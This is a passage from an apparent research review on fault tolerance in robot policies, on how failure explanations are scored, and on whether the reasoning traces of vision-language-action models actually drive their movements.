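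A curve like this can be used to set a deadline for a failure detector. If the success rate after release halves once a fault has lasted 40 steps, a detector that takes 60 steps to warn is too slow for recovery but might still allow a safe stop. The deadline will vary with the joint. When a joint stayed locked for the whole episode, π0.5's success rate fell from 96.6 per cent to 86.9 per cent for one of the wrist joints, 57.4 per cent for the base and 0 for the shoulder joint that raises and lowers the arm.

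Stiff joints also lowered success. The arm could still reach every position, but it responded to commands differently from the arm in the training data. Jo and colleagues therefore add a small network that detects the faulty joint from recent movements and corrects the commands. The network raised π0.5's average success with a locked joint from 48.4 to 55.2 per cent.

*CAPABLE* (Khoshnazar, Dehghani Tezerjani and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that lets a robot continue after a joint fault. The usual practice, according to the paper, is to halt the robot, which is safe but expensive if repairs are slow or the robot is hard to reach. The method compares each joint's movement with the commands to estimate how much the joint can still move, without any label for the fault. A second policy, trained by trial and error, then adds a limited correction to each command. In 28 simulated tasks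 with a locked joint that had never been faulty in training, success rose from 24.8 to 59.3 per cent. In 16 of those tasks, the uncorrected policy had never succeeded with that joint locked.

A simpler approach is to give the policy information about which joints are weak. Arslan and Erkent (2026) do this in *Health-Conditioned Vision-Language-Action Models for Malfunction-Aware Robot Control* with a health value for each joint. These values must come from another source because the policy does not detect faults. Compared with the original policy, success rose from 45 to 89 per cent with a slightly weakened shoulder, but fell from 100 to 71 per cent with a severely weakened base joint. An adaptation for faults therefore needs testing on faults that the original policy already handled well.

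Compensating for a fault can also hide it. A technician may not inspect an arm that still finishes most of its tasks, so the robot should report a weak joint even while compensating for it. Continuing is not always wise, either. Under Arora and colleagues' reward, continuing with a 59.3 per cent chance of success is better than a safe stop only if the stop is worth less than 0.593 of a finished task. A stop may be worth that little for an arm on a spacecraft, which nobody can repair, but this is less likely in a kitchen with the owner in the next room.

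## Whether an explanation describes the situation correctly

A robot that reports a weak joint helps its technician only if the joint is weak. To check an explanation's accuracy, a tester must establish what happened and then decide whether the explanation matches it. Mistakes can occur at both stages, and some very high accuracy scores depend heavily on how the tester designed the questions.

### From recordings to a diagnosis

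Liu, Bahety and Song (2023), in *REFLECT*, built an early system that explains robot failures by turning recordings into text and giving the text to a language model, GPT-4. In one of their examples, a robot has to boil a pot of water:

1. Software detects the objects in each camera frame, works out their states and positions ("pot, filled with water", "inside robot gripper") and labels any sounds.
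2. It keeps only the moments when something changes, a sound starts or stops, or a step of the plan ends.
3. GPT-4 checks whether each step achieved its purpose. At 00:44 the robot should have put the pot on the stove, but its gripper is empty.
4. GPT-4 reads the earlier observations, finds that something fell at 00:36, and explains that the robot dropped the pot on the way to the stove.
5. Given the explanation and the current state of the kitchen, GPT-4 writes a new plan for finishing the task.

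If every step succeeded but the task still failed, GPT-4 looks for a mistake in the plan.

Liu and colleagues tested REFLECT on RoboFail, a set of 100 simulated failures and 30 failures of a real robot arm controlled by a person. Human raters accepted 88.4 per cent of the explanations for simulated execution failures, such as a dropped pot, but only 68.8 per cent for real ones. The simulator supplied perfect object detection, which probably explains part of the gap. Without sound, the figure for the real arm fell to 50 per cent, though with so few real failures the difference amounts to only a handful of cases. *I Can Tell What I am Doing* (2024) compared its system with REFLECT on a robot that had no microphone, which may have put REFLECT at a disadvantage.

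Later groups trained models on pictures or videos of failures, which takes far more examples. *AHA* (Duan, Pumacay and colleagues, 2024) creates these examples by spoiling successful simulated demonstrations, for instance by loosening the gripper halfway through a movement. *RoboFAC* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses videos instead of still pictures and adds questions about how to correct the fault. *Diagnose, Correct, and Learn from Manipulation Failures via Visual Symbols* (Zeng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses failures recorded on a real two-armed robot. *Guardian* (Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) combines spoiled simulations with real recordings.

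| Work | Size | Origin of the failures | Types of fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duan and colleagues | 49,000 picture-and-question pairs | Simulation | 7 |
| Ye and colleagues | 9,440 failed episodes, 78,623 questions | Simulation, plus 480 real episodes | 6 |
| Zeng and colleagues | 4,545 failed episodes, 58,128 questions | Real robot | 4 |
| Pacaud and colleagues | 36,000 examples, about half of them failures | Simulation and altered real recordings | 11 |

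### Picking the fault from a list

Multiple-choice answers are easy to mark, but the score depends on the options offered. When Zeng and colleagues asked general-purpose models whether a robot had completed its task, GPT-4o was right 93.4 per cent of the time. But 87 per cent of the episodes in their collection are failures, so if the test episodes have a similar mix, a model that always answered "failed" would do almost as well.

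GPT-4o correctly identified the step in which the failure began 13.9 per cent of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the general models, did so 33.5 per cent of the time. Both models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may do better. A much smaller model that Zeng and colleagues trained on their own data reached 93.5 per cent, but at least 17 of the 22 tasks in the test also appear in the training data, so this figure is weak evidence of how well the model would do on unfamiliar tasks.

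Ye and colleagues report an even higher score, 96.9 per cent, for finding the failed step in simulated videos. Each question lists the right step and four others drawn at random from the whole dataset, so a video of a robot stacking cubes may come with options about a microwave door, which a model can rule out without noticing the fault. Options from the same task would make a harder and more useful test. The same model was right 63.8 per cent of the time when it chose among the six types of fault, which are the same for every video.

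The model also did badly on tests from other groups. Pacaud and colleagues asked it whether an action had succeeded or a plan was correct. It was right for 25 per cent of the actions in RoboFail, compared with 80 per cent for GPT-4o. On a second set, in which half the plans were correct, it was right 2 per cent of the time. Random guessing would score about 50 per cent, so the model was probably giving answers in the wrong form. It had learned from videos of whole episodes, but this test used still pictures. *KITE* (2026), a newer method that supplies a general model with selected key frames, reports its main results on RoboFAC's questions, so results from other datasets would be useful.

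### Counting shared words

An explanation in free text can mention faults that are not on any list, but it is harder to mark. One common approach is to count the words it shares with a reference explanation. ROUGE-L, a measure from research on text summaries, uses the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that series has L words, the reference has m and the answer has n, then, giving equal weight to missing and surplus words,

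ROUGE-L = 2L / (m + n).

Suppose a robot drops a cup and the reference explanation is "the cup slipped because the grip was too high", which has nine words.

| Answer | Correct? | L | n | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cup slipped because the grip was too weak | No | 8 | 9 | 0.89 |
| Grip too high | Yes | 3 | 3 | 0.50 |
| Held too near the rim | Yes | 1 | 5 | 0.14 |

The wrong answer scores much higher because it differs from the reference only in the word that gives the cause. A technician who believed it would tighten the robot's grip, and the robot might then crush the next cup while still holding it too high. Cosine similarity, which compares numerical representations of the two texts, can capture the relation between "near the rim" and "high". But it can still give a high score to two sentences that differ only in the cause, because most of their content is the same.

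Duan and colleagues scored the same models by four methods, which disagree considerably. These are three of the four on their simulated test set:

| Model | ROUGE-L | Correct on success or failure | Score from a language-model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 (general) | 0.061 | 8.0% | 0.648 |
| AHA-7B (trained on failures) | 0.434 | 69.1% | 0.695 |
| AHA-13B (trained on failures) | 0.446 | 70.2% | 0.768 |
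| GPT-4o (general) | 0.251 | 50.0% | 0.784 |

The AHA models score highest on ROUGE-L partly because they were trained on sentences built from the same templates as the reference answers. LLaVA was almost never right about whether the robot had failed, probably because it rarely gave a usable yes or no. The judge still scored it only slightly below AHA-7B.

### Language models as judges

A judge is a language model that reads the question, the reference and the new answer, and gives a mark. Ye and colleagues ask GPT-4 for three marks from 0 to 5, for correctness, relevance and completeness, and convert the average to a scale of 100. An answer that wrongly blames a weak grip for the dropped cup might get 1 for correctness, 5 for relevance and 3 for completeness, which comes to 60. Their model scores 56.1 for its explanations of real videos, which is an average mark and not the percentage of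 explanations that are right.

On simulated videos, the same model scores 99.8 for explanation but picks the right type of fault only 63.8 per cent of the time. If nearly all its explanations named the right fault, choosing the type should be easy. The reference explanations may be too vague to expose the errors, since GPT-4o wrote them from notes on each fault, with instructions to use "rich language" instead of numbers. The model may also have learned the usual wording for each of the 14 simulated tasks. Reporting correctness separately, and checking whether the fault in the explanation matches the one on the list, would help to settle this.

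Evidence about how an explanation's length affects a judge's scores comes mainly from chatbots. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Lianmin Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained lists and padded them with reworded copies of the same items. GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude preferred the padded answer about 91 per cent of the time, and GPT-4 about 9 per cent. A stronger judge is therefore less prone to this error, but a tester should still check the one in use. For robot failures, the tester could pad and polish some wrong explanations, cut the right ones to a few words, and see whether the right ones still score higher.

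A model used as a judge may also favour models from its own family. In Ye and colleagues' benchmark, GPT-4o wrote the reference explanations, GPT-4 marks the answers, and GPT-4o is one of the models tested. Zeng and colleagues use GPT-4o to mark open questions, and GPT-4o scores highest among the general models on these, with 40.0 against 32.5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On multiple-choice questions, which need no judge, Gemini leads GPT-4o by 54.6 to 48.2. Reference answers drafted by a model could also favour its family. A large Qwen model drafted the reasons for failure before people corrected them, and a smaller Qwen model scores higher than GPT-4o and Gemini on that question.

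Family preference would produce this pattern, but so would ordinary differences in skill. Gemini has a low average on the open questions largely because it scores poorly on those about how to avoid the failure, and it beats GPT-4o on another type of open question.

A second judge from a different company gives better evidence of whether a judge favours its own company's models. *How Good are Foundation Models in Step-by-Step Embodied Reasoning?* (Dissanayake, Heakl and colleagues, 2025) used both GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B to mark the reasoning of several models. OpenAI's o4-mini beat Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by 4.1 points when OpenAI's GPT-4o was the judge and by 4.2 points when Qwen was, so in this comparison, at least, GPT-4o did not favour the OpenAI model.

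They also compared GPT-4o with three human volunteers on 50 questions. GPT-4o gave Gemini's answers an average of 60.0, and the volunteers gave them 65.0. For answers written by people, the averages were 80.9 and 84.5. GPT-4o was slightly stricter than the volunteers by about the same amount in both cases, which suggests that it can compare groups of answers fairly.

Similar averages do not show that a judge is right about individual answers. If a judge and a person each accept 30 of 50 answers, their averages are identical, but they may agree on as few as 10. Cohen's kappa measures agreement on individual answers after allowing for chance:

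κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If the judge and the person each accept 60 per cent of the answers at random, they will agree 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52 per cent of the time. If they actually agree on 80 per cent, κ is (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.58. This matters to a technician with one broken robot, who needs that robot's explanation to be right.

### Testing the correction on the robot

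A more practical test is to give the robot the proposed correction and let it try again. In Liu and colleagues' simulated execution failures, the new plan completed the task in 79.1 per cent of cases when GPT-4 had an explanation and in 41.9 per cent when it did not.

However, a successful correction is weak evidence that the explanation was right. Liu and colleagues tested one simpler version of their system that explained 76.7 per cent of cases correctly and corrected 51.2 per cent, and another that explained only 55.8 per cent correctly but corrected 65.1 per cent. A correction can succeed despite a wrong explanation because the same plan can fix different failures. For example, picking the pot up and putting it on the stove works whether the pot slipped or the arm knocked it against a cupboard.

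A robot may also succeed simply because it gets another try. Ye and colleagues measured this by giving a real robot arm up to five attempts at four cube tasks, with and without advice.

| Source of advice | Success after one attempt | Success after five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 47.5% |
| GPT-4o | 40.0% | 56.3% |
| RoboFAC, on movements | 45.0% | 61.3% |
| RoboFAC, on the order of subtasks | 41.3% | 50.0% |

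The best advice raised the final success rate by almost 14 points. Retrying alone increased the rate by 17.5 points between the first attempt and the fifth, compared with 16.3 points in the condition with the best advice. The full advantage of that advice was already present after the first attempt, so this experiment does not show that repeated diagnosis helps more than retrying.

Zeng and colleagues tested corrections on three real tasks, with 63 trials per method. Two versions of the policy π0.5 succeeded in 32 and 33 trials without help, and two correction methods succeeded in 46 and 47. Comparing these methods with a policy that retries after each detected failure, but without a diagnosis, would show how much the diagnosis contributed.

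A correct diagnosis can also fail this test because the policy can't follow the advice. Ye and colleagues' arm usually moved in the advised direction but was insensitive to exact distances. Zeng and colleagues draw arrows and other symbols on the camera picture, and *FailSafe* (2025) supplies movement commands the robot can carry out directly. These methods make a retry a better test of the diagnosis, but whoever repairs the robot still needs an explanation in words.

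### Right answers and poor reasoning

A model can pick the right action and give bad reasons for it. Dissanayake and colleagues therefore score the reasoning and the final answer separately, using 1,112 questions about robots and people performing physical tasks. A judge scores each chain of reasoning from 1 to 10 on ten criteria, including safety, spatial accuracy, missing steps and invented details. The reasoning score is the average of the ten scores and does not depend on whether the final answer was right.

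The leading models rank differently on reasoning and on final answers. o4-mini has the highest reasoning score, at 76.3 per cent, compared with 72.3 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Gemini scores higher on final answers, with 60.6 per cent to o4-mini's 58.1. On one group of questions, Nvidia's Cosmos-R1 has the best final answers of the nine models, at 85.2 per cent. Qwen2.5-VL-32B has better reasoning than Cosmos-R1 on those questions but scores only 72.3 per cent for its answers.

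A chain of reasoning can score highly for safety and conciseness and still contain the error that makes the answer wrong, so o4-mini's reasoning scores do not show that it often reasons well and then fails at the last step. The scores also depend on a reference chain, so a valid argument that takes another route may lose points. One of the ten criteria, which the benchmark calls "faithfulness", measures agreement with the reference steps, not whether the steps produced the model's answer.

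In *Before We Trust Them*, Han, Seo and colleagues (2026) looked for navigation errors that high success rates conceal. They ran each model 100 times on every task. On a map where the only route to the goal crosses a cell with unknown contents, GPT-5 gave an acceptable answer in 93 runs. Its failures included diagonal moves, which the instructions forbade. All 100 runs used the same map, so the 93 per cent measures how consistently GPT-5 solves that one problem. Its success rate on other maps could differ.

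Some models also invented facts or options. In a written fire emergency that mentioned important thesis materials, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose to go to the exit in 67 of 100 runs, towards the materials in 32, and to a server room in one. The server room was one of the possible answers but was not in the description. In another task, models had to choose picture (a) or (b) to fill a gap in a sequence, and some answered (c) or (j).

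Han and colleagues found the invented reasoning by reading the outputs, but did not score it. Most of their examples involve wrong answers, and these show that a system with a good average can still fail seriously. To measure how often a right answer relies on an invented fact, a tester would also have to check the reasoning in successful runs and report the share of correct answers whose reasoning contains at least one false statement.

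### Establishing the true cause

All these scores assume that somebody knows why the robot failed. The usual test of a cause is whether the failure would have happened without it. Suppose the robot gripped a wet cup too high and dropped it, but would have held on if the cup had been dry or the grip lower. Both the wetness and the high grip are then causes, and a benchmark that accepts only "the grip was too high" will reject the correct answer "the cup was wet". If either problem alone would have made the cup slip, removing just one would not have prevented the failure, so neither counts as a cause under this test.

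One of Liu and colleagues' examples has a similar difficulty. A robot puts a pot on the fourth burner and turns on the second. Their system places the failure at the moment when the robot turned on the burner, but the moment when the robot put down the pot would be an equally good answer. Either moving the pot or switching burners would solve the problem, so a fair answer key would accept both answers. Liu and colleagues report that planning failures are harder to locate because they usually do not belong to a single moment.

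Introducing faults deliberately makes the cause of a failure easier to establish. If a simulated demonstration succeeds and then fails after one change to the gripper's angle, the change caused the failure. Pacaud and colleagues do something similar with real recordings. They leave a successful video unchanged but alter the instruction, so that a robot that correctly picked up a spoon appears to have ignored a request for a fork. The researchers know exactly what the mismatch is, although nothing went physically wrong.

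A description of a fault can be inaccurate even when the fault is known. Ye and colleagues had people compare the machine-written descriptions with the videos, and removed 3,809 episodes (31 per cent of those checked) because the description did not match the video well enough.

Natural failures may also be harder to explain than artificial ones, because a policy can go wrong through several small errors. Pacaud and colleagues labelled 276 simulated failures of a working policy by hand and found that the types occurred in roughly the same proportions as in their artificial data. This suggests that the artificial mix of faults is realistic, but it does not show that natural failures are equally easy to diagnose. Recordings of real robots don't necessarily help, because people often cause the failures in them. In Zeng and colleagues' collection, a person was controlling the robot in at least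 4,338 of the 4,545 failed episodes.

People judge what the correct explanation of a natural failure is, and they disagree. Ye and colleagues measured agreement on a tenth of their data and obtained a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.86, which is high on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. But their raters marked how well a finished description fitted the video, and people may accept a plausible cause that they would not have named themselves. A stricter test would have two people independently write down the cause before seeing any suggestion.

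Human scoring can also hide doubt. Liu and colleagues' raters compared each generated explanation with the reference explanation in the dataset. They could answer "unsure", but the researchers left those answers out of the majority vote and asked for new scores when there was a tie or more than one rater was unsure. The final score therefore counts every explanation as either right or wrong. Sometimes, though, a correct explanation should express doubt. A video may show a cup sliding out of the gripper without showing whether the grip was too weak or the cup was wet. The most accurate explanation is then "the cup slipped, and the video does not show why", but a judge that rewards completeness will probably prefer a confident guess.

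## Whether an explanation reflects what caused the action

Suppose a robot carries a full mug of tea slowly past a sofa, and its reasoning trace reads "the mug is full, so I am moving slowly". The people who recorded the training demonstrations always slowed down beside the sofa because the gap is narrow, and the robot moves just as slowly there with an empty mug. In the open part of the room, it carries a full mug at full speed. The trace is accurate about the mug being full, but it is not faithful, because the tea had no effect on the robot's speed. An owner who relied on the trace would expect the robot to take the same care with a bowl of soup.

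The trace is also plausible, meaning that most people would find it convincing. In a 2020 paper on explaining language models, Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg distinguished plausibility from faithfulness. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) concludes from that paper that testing faithfulness requires an intervention, in which the tester changes something and sees what happens to the action.

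An explanation can be faithful without affecting the action. A speedometer shows a car's speed correctly, but covering it does not slow the car. In the same way, a robot's network might estimate that a mug is full of tea, then use that estimate both to move slowly and to produce a sentence about the tea. Robot researchers often ask the stricter question of whether the text itself influences the movement, because if it does, a person could correct the robot by correcting the text.

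### Comparing the plan with the movement

The easiest test is to check whether the robot then does what its trace describes. Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *When Reasoning Helps Action* on DeepThinkVLA, a policy for robot arms that writes a new trace before every ten movement commands. About 81 per cent of its traces described an upcoming grasp or release. The gripper moved as described in 9.0 per cent of these cases, moved the opposite way in 14.9 per cent, and moved no more than 2 millimetres in the other 76.1 per cent.

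The last figure is less serious than it looks, because an arm may still be moving toward the object when the trace describes a grasp. Movements opposite to those in the trace are harder to explain by timing. After a trace that described a release, the gripper closed nearly three times as often as it opened.

Agreement between a robot's reasoning trace and its action is weak evidence that the trace influenced the action. *OneTwoVLA (2025)* describes a robot that reached for the wrong place when its trace gave the wrong location for some food. The trace may have caused the wrong movement, or a single perception error may have caused both.

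Disagreement between a trace and the car's movement can be misleading too. Nguyen and colleagues tested ORION, a driving VLA, and two versions of Alpamayo, a family of driving VLAs from Nvidia. At low speeds, ORION's movement matched its trace 96.5 per cent of the time when the trace specified acceleration and 85.7 per cent when it specified slowing down. For Alpamayo 1.5, agreement fell to 13 per cent at one stage of the approach to a stopped car, mainly because Alpamayo braked early and its traces still specified braking when the car was already barely moving.

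Some researchers use agreement between a robot's text and its movements to improve robots as well as to test them. *Do What You Say (2025)* checks movements against the written plan while the robot runs, and reports that most task failures happen because the movements do not carry out the plan. *From Reasoning to Action (2026)* rewards a policy during training when its movements match its description of them. A policy could get this reward by learning to describe movements it would have made anyway, so a higher score would not show that the text influences the movements any more than before.

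Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, set out formally what agreement can establish. They divide a driving trace into a description of the scene, a justification and a chosen manoeuvre, followed by the planned path. Then they check five pairs for consistency:

1. the camera image and the description
2. the description and the justification
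3. the justification and the manoeuvre
4. the manoeuvre and the path
5. the justification and the path

Let R be 1 for a consistent pair and 0 for an inconsistent one. The consistency of the whole trace is

F = R₁ × R₂ × R₃ × R₄ × R₅,

so one contradiction reduces it to 0. If each stage depends only on the stage before it, and the judge makes no mistakes, then F is always 1. The reverse does not hold, because a policy could write a perfectly consistent trace and compute its path straight from the image.

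Requiring each stage to depend only on the one before is also too strict for most robot arms. "Move to the cup" does not give the cup's position to the millimetre, so the policy has to use the image again even when the sentence is faithful.

Foutter and colleagues compared two planners on driving data from Germany. The first, trained only for accurate paths, passed all five checks in 43.4 per cent of cases. The second was also rewarded for consistency and passed in 61.4 per cent, though its average path error was slightly higher, at 4.32 metres against 4.17. The comparison is probably biased towards the second planner, because they used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro both to judge the results and to label the examples used for the consistency reward.

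### Replacing the trace

To test whether the text affects the movement, a tester can intervene after the policy writes its trace and before it computes the movement:

1. Record the trace and the movement that the policy produces from an image and an instruction.
2. Run the policy again with the same image, instruction and random seed, but replace the trace with a different one, or delete it.
3. Compare the two movements.

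The editing itself might disturb the policy. Nguyen and colleagues checked for this by putting each policy's own trace back through their editing software, and the movement did not change in any of 24 experiments.

Testing nonsense traces is also important. Nguyen and colleagues inserted a trace that ORION had generated while braking at every step of a simulated drive on an empty road. They then repeated the test with scrambled versions of it.

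| Inserted text | Steps with a shorter predicted distance | Average change in distance |
|---|---|---|
| The braking trace | 81.9% | −0.44 m |
| The same words in random order | 81.4% | −0.43 m |
| The word "depicts", repeated | 90.4% | −0.85 m |

ORION's text affects the car's movements, but apparently not through the text's meaning. A tester who stopped after the first row would have concluded that the trace steers the car, and ORION's high agreement scores would have supported that conclusion.

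Alpamayo 1.5 did respond to the meaning of the inserted text. On the same empty road, text about a pedestrian shortened the distance it planned to cover in the next two seconds by 0.35 metres on average, and text about a car shortened it by 0.39 metres. Text that called for acceleration lengthened it by 0.08 metres. When the text about a car stayed in place for 5.9 seconds, the vehicle ended up 20.1 metres behind where it would otherwise have been. On another route, Alpamayo 1.5 got stuck in all four trials, with traces about speed bumps and animals that did not exist. When Nguyen and colleagues inserted the text that called for acceleration, it finished the route every time.

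These effects may be smaller on real roads. Alpamayo learned from real camera images, and Nguyen and colleagues think the simulator's unfamiliar images weakened Alpamayo's vision and increased the text's influence. They also report that this influence depends on how visually prominent an obstacle is.

An earlier version, Alpamayo R1, responded three to five times more weakly. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the difference to the extra training that version 1.5 received to align its text with its actions. But version 1.5 also has a stronger base network and more training data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of that training.

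Karnik and colleagues tested whether correcting Alpamayo 1.5's traces makes it drive better. They trained a second model to detect when a trace was going wrong and steer the choice of the next words, which raised the share of correct traces from 75.9 to 90.0 per cent. The collision rate fell from 15.3 to 10.7 per cent on the 300 of the 888 clips where the original policy had strayed furthest from the recorded path.

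The benefit over all 888 clips is much less clear. The percentages correspond to a fall from 46 to 32 collisions in the 300 difficult clips and a rise from 98 to 104 in the rest. Selecting the clips on which the original policy did worst also favours any altered version, since some of those runs were probably unlucky. However, another way of choosing better traces did not reduce collisions on the same 300 clips, so luck may not fully explain the improvement.

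### One robot policy, two conclusions

Karnik and colleagues applied the same correction method to DeepThinkVLA. The share of correct statements about whether the robot was holding something rose from 69.3 to 90.2 per cent, but task success stayed at about 78 per cent over 1,509 episodes. The new text changed the outcome of 145 episodes, turning 68 failures into successes and 77 successes into failures.

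They then replaced the traces entirely in 100 episodes. DeepThinkVLA succeeded in 86 per cent with its own traces, 89 per cent with correct ones, 90 per cent with gibberish and 91 per cent with none. Reversing the stated action, for example from "grasp" to "release", also gave 91 per cent. None of these differences is statistically significant, and 100 episodes could miss a true effect of up to about 10 points. The text did affect the movements, since between 19 and 27 per cent of the edited traces led to a different gripper command, but the movements did not change in the way the text described.

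In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) reached almost the opposite conclusion about the same policy. They used LIBERO-Goal, a set of ten tasks set in the same scene, so the image does not show which task the robot should do. They swapped the names of objects in the instruction, the trace or both, and ran 600 episodes per condition.

| Instruction | Trace | Success |
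|---|---|---|
| Correct | The policy's own | 97.3% |
| Correct | The policy's own, with objects swapped | 76.5% |
| Objects swapped | Written from the swapped instruction | 11.5% |
| Objects swapped | Written from the correct instruction | 59.3% |

When the instruction was wrong, a correct trace raised success by 47.8 points and helped on all ten tasks. Before the test, Trinh and colleagues predicted that success would come within 5 to 15 points of the normal rate, but it fell 38 points short. Some of the improvement may come from removing a misleading trace rather than supplying a correct one. Running the wrong instruction with no trace would separate the two effects.

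The results are compatible because the tests differed in whether the policy had to get its goal from the trace. Karnik and colleagues always left the correct instruction in place, so the policy could get its goal from the instruction. In the last row of the table, the goal appears only in the trace. When Trinh and colleagues swapped objects in the trace but kept the correct instruction, success fell by only 3.2 to 6.2 points on the other three LIBERO suites, and 100 episodes would probably not reveal a loss that small.

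DeepThinkVLA may identify its target partly from the trace but use its cameras to time the closing of the gripper. If so, an operator could sometimes redirect the robot by changing "stove" to "bowl" in the trace, but could not make it retry a grasp by writing there that the gripper is empty.

Other policies depend more heavily on the text. Trinh and colleagues describe a test that paired each trace from the GraspVLA policy with an instruction for a different task. The robot completed the task described in the trace in 94.2 per cent of trials and never completed the instructed task. They also describe an experiment by Michał Zawalski and colleagues, in which using human feedback to rewrite the traces raised a robot's success on its hardest tasks from 32 to 80 per cent.

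### Learning from traces without using them

Training on traces can improve a policy that never writes one. A network has to learn to locate the cup in order to describe where it is, and it can use that ability to move the arm whether or not it writes the description.

Chen, Belkhale and colleagues (2025), in *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning*, tested this by leaving the trace out of some training examples, so that the trained policy could act without writing one. This policy and one that wrote full traces both succeeded about 90 per cent of the time on LIBERO-90, a set of simulated tasks, and both did better than a policy trained without traces. Replacing the traces with meaningless filler did not help, so the benefit did not come simply from extra computation. On a real arm, the policy that wrote full traces was about three times slower but did best, so the written text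 may still contribute there.

*More Than Meets the Eye? (2025)* reports a similar pattern for driving. Removing the reasoning text barely changed the planning scores of the models it tested, but removing the information about the car's own motion and route lowered them considerably. The paper suggests that the text is a by-product of training rather than a step in the decision.

An improvement from training on traces therefore doesn't show that a policy uses its traces. The evidence so far suggests that Alpamayo 1.5 responds to the meaning of its text, ORION responds to the words but not their meaning, and DeepThinkVLA responds mainly to the names of objects when nothing else reveals the goal.

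### Explanations that change in the fog

In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) damaged the camera images instead of the text and measured whether the explanation and the planned path changed together. They ran Alpamayo R1 on 1,996 recorded driving scenarios. For each scenario, the model gave a short explanation and a path of 64 points covering the next 6.4 seconds, once from the clean images and once from each of eight damaged versions. The damage consisted of random noise at four strengths, darkening, brightening, light fog and heavy fog.

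This gave 15,968 comparisons between a clean run and a damaged one. Priyadershi and Frtunikj counted an explanation as changed if even one word differed, which happened in 34 per cent of cases. The path deviated from the clean one by an average of 21.8 metres when the explanation changed and 4.1 metres when it stayed the same.

A deviation of 21.8 metres sounds as if the car would end up on another road, but the measure is not the average distance between the two paths. As the paper defines it, the deviation is

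√(d₁² + d₂² + … + d₆₄²),

where each d is the distance between corresponding points on the two paths. If every point moves by the same distance d, the formula gives 8d. On that assumption, 21.8 metres corresponds to a shift of about 2.7 metres at each point, and 4.1 metres to about half a metre. A shift of 2.7 metres can still put a car in the wrong lane.

A deviation is also not necessarily an error, because the new path may be closer to the human driver's. The average distance from the human's path was 2.00 metres with clean images and 2.30 metres with the strongest noise, the worst of the eight conditions.

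Priyadershi and Frtunikj report a correlation of 0.99 between changes in the explanation and deviations in the path, based on only eight data points, one for each kind of damage. The kinds of damage that change more explanations also move the paths further, which would happen if worse images simply degraded both. Across the individual comparisons, the correlation is 0.53, so whether the text changed accounts for about 28 per cent of the variation in deviation.

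The strength of the damage does not explain the whole relationship, since the correlation within a single kind of damage ranges from 0.38 for the strongest noise to 0.64 for light fog. But the explanation and the path could still have a common cause, and Priyadershi and Frtunikj acknowledge that the relationship is correlational. In one of their examples, noise changes the explanation from keeping a distance from the vehicle ahead to keeping the lane because nothing needs attention. If the model no longer detects the vehicle, that could change both the explanation and the path, even if neither affects the other.

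Some scenes may also be difficult enough that a small disturbance changes both the text and the path. In *When and How Severely (2026)*, the same two researchers sorted the clips by type and found that the average path error on clean images was 1.31 metres for keeping a lane and 2.47 metres for stopping at a signal.

Random numbers could also make the explanation and the path change together. Priyadershi and Frtunikj reset the random seed before each run, but Alpamayo uses random numbers both to choose its words and to generate its path. If it draws them from one sequence, a change in the explanation's length would change the numbers left for the path, which alone could change the path. Comparing runs on clean images with different seeds would show how often the text and the path change together without image damage.

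A better test of cause would combine the damaged image with the explanation from the clean image. If the path moved back towards the clean path, the text would have caused some of the deviation. Nguyen and colleagues found that inserted text has a weak effect on Alpamayo R1, so the text probably contributes to the deviation but seems unlikely to account for a fivefold difference.

Priyadershi and Frtunikj tested the model without explanations by cutting each one off after one word fragment, and its average path error rose from 2.06 to 2.33 metres. This suggests that writing the explanation helps, but it does not show that the meaning matters, because they did not test nonsense text of the same length. The error may also have risen simply because the model had to act in an unfamiliar way.

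A changed explanation could be a useful warning even if it does not cause the deviation. With the weakest noise, checking for a change caught 78.7 per cent of deviations over 5 metres and gave a false alarm in 4.1 per cent of the other cases. But the test compares each explanation with one from an undamaged image of the same moment, and a car in real fog does not have that image.

### Changing the cause in the scene

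If a trace attributes a lane change to a fallen tree blocking the road, a tester can remove the tree and see whether the car stays in its lane. The tester can also add a hazard and see whether both the trace and the path change. If the hazard appears in the trace but the path stays the same, the hazard cannot be the reason for the path.

Foutter and colleagues used Gemini to edit hazards such as fires, oncoming vehicles and falling cyclists into 66 driving scenes. Alpamayo 1.5's text was appropriate to the hazard in 16.9 per cent of cases and its path in 15.4 per cent. Both were appropriate, and for the right reason, in 4.6 per cent. In one scene, the plan in the text was to give way to a cyclist, but the car steered without slowing down. The planner that Foutter and colleagues had rewarded for consistency had the highest joint rate, at 7.6 per cent.

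The reported 1.6-fold improvement amounts to about five scenes against three. The low scores also mix unfaithful explanations with missed hazards, because a model that does not notice the hazard fails the test without being unfaithful. Counting only the scenes in which the text identified the hazard is more informative. In those scenes, the path followed from the stated reason in 3 of about 11 for Alpamayo 1.5 and 5 of about 12 for the planner with the consistency reward. These numbers are too small to rank the two models.

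A model might also miss a hazard painted into an image that it would recognise on a real road, since none of these models had trained on AI-generated images. Even when both the text and the path respond to the hazard, the test does not show that one led to the other, because the image could have influenced them separately. It does show that the trace named something that affected the path, which may be all an accident investigator needs.

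A tester should also change things that should not affect the action. *CausalDriveBench (2026)* sorts the visible objects in each scene into active causes of the car's behaviour, dormant causes and distractors, and tests both the model's answers about causes and its planned path. If removing a distractor changes the car's path, the car is reacting to something its explanation is unlikely to mention.

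### Hiding parts of the picture

For robots that write no trace, a tester can hide parts of the camera image instead. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Interpretability*, do this as follows:

1. Record the command that the policy gives for the full image.
2. Blur a random selection of small patches and record the new command.
3. Calculate the squared difference between the two commands.
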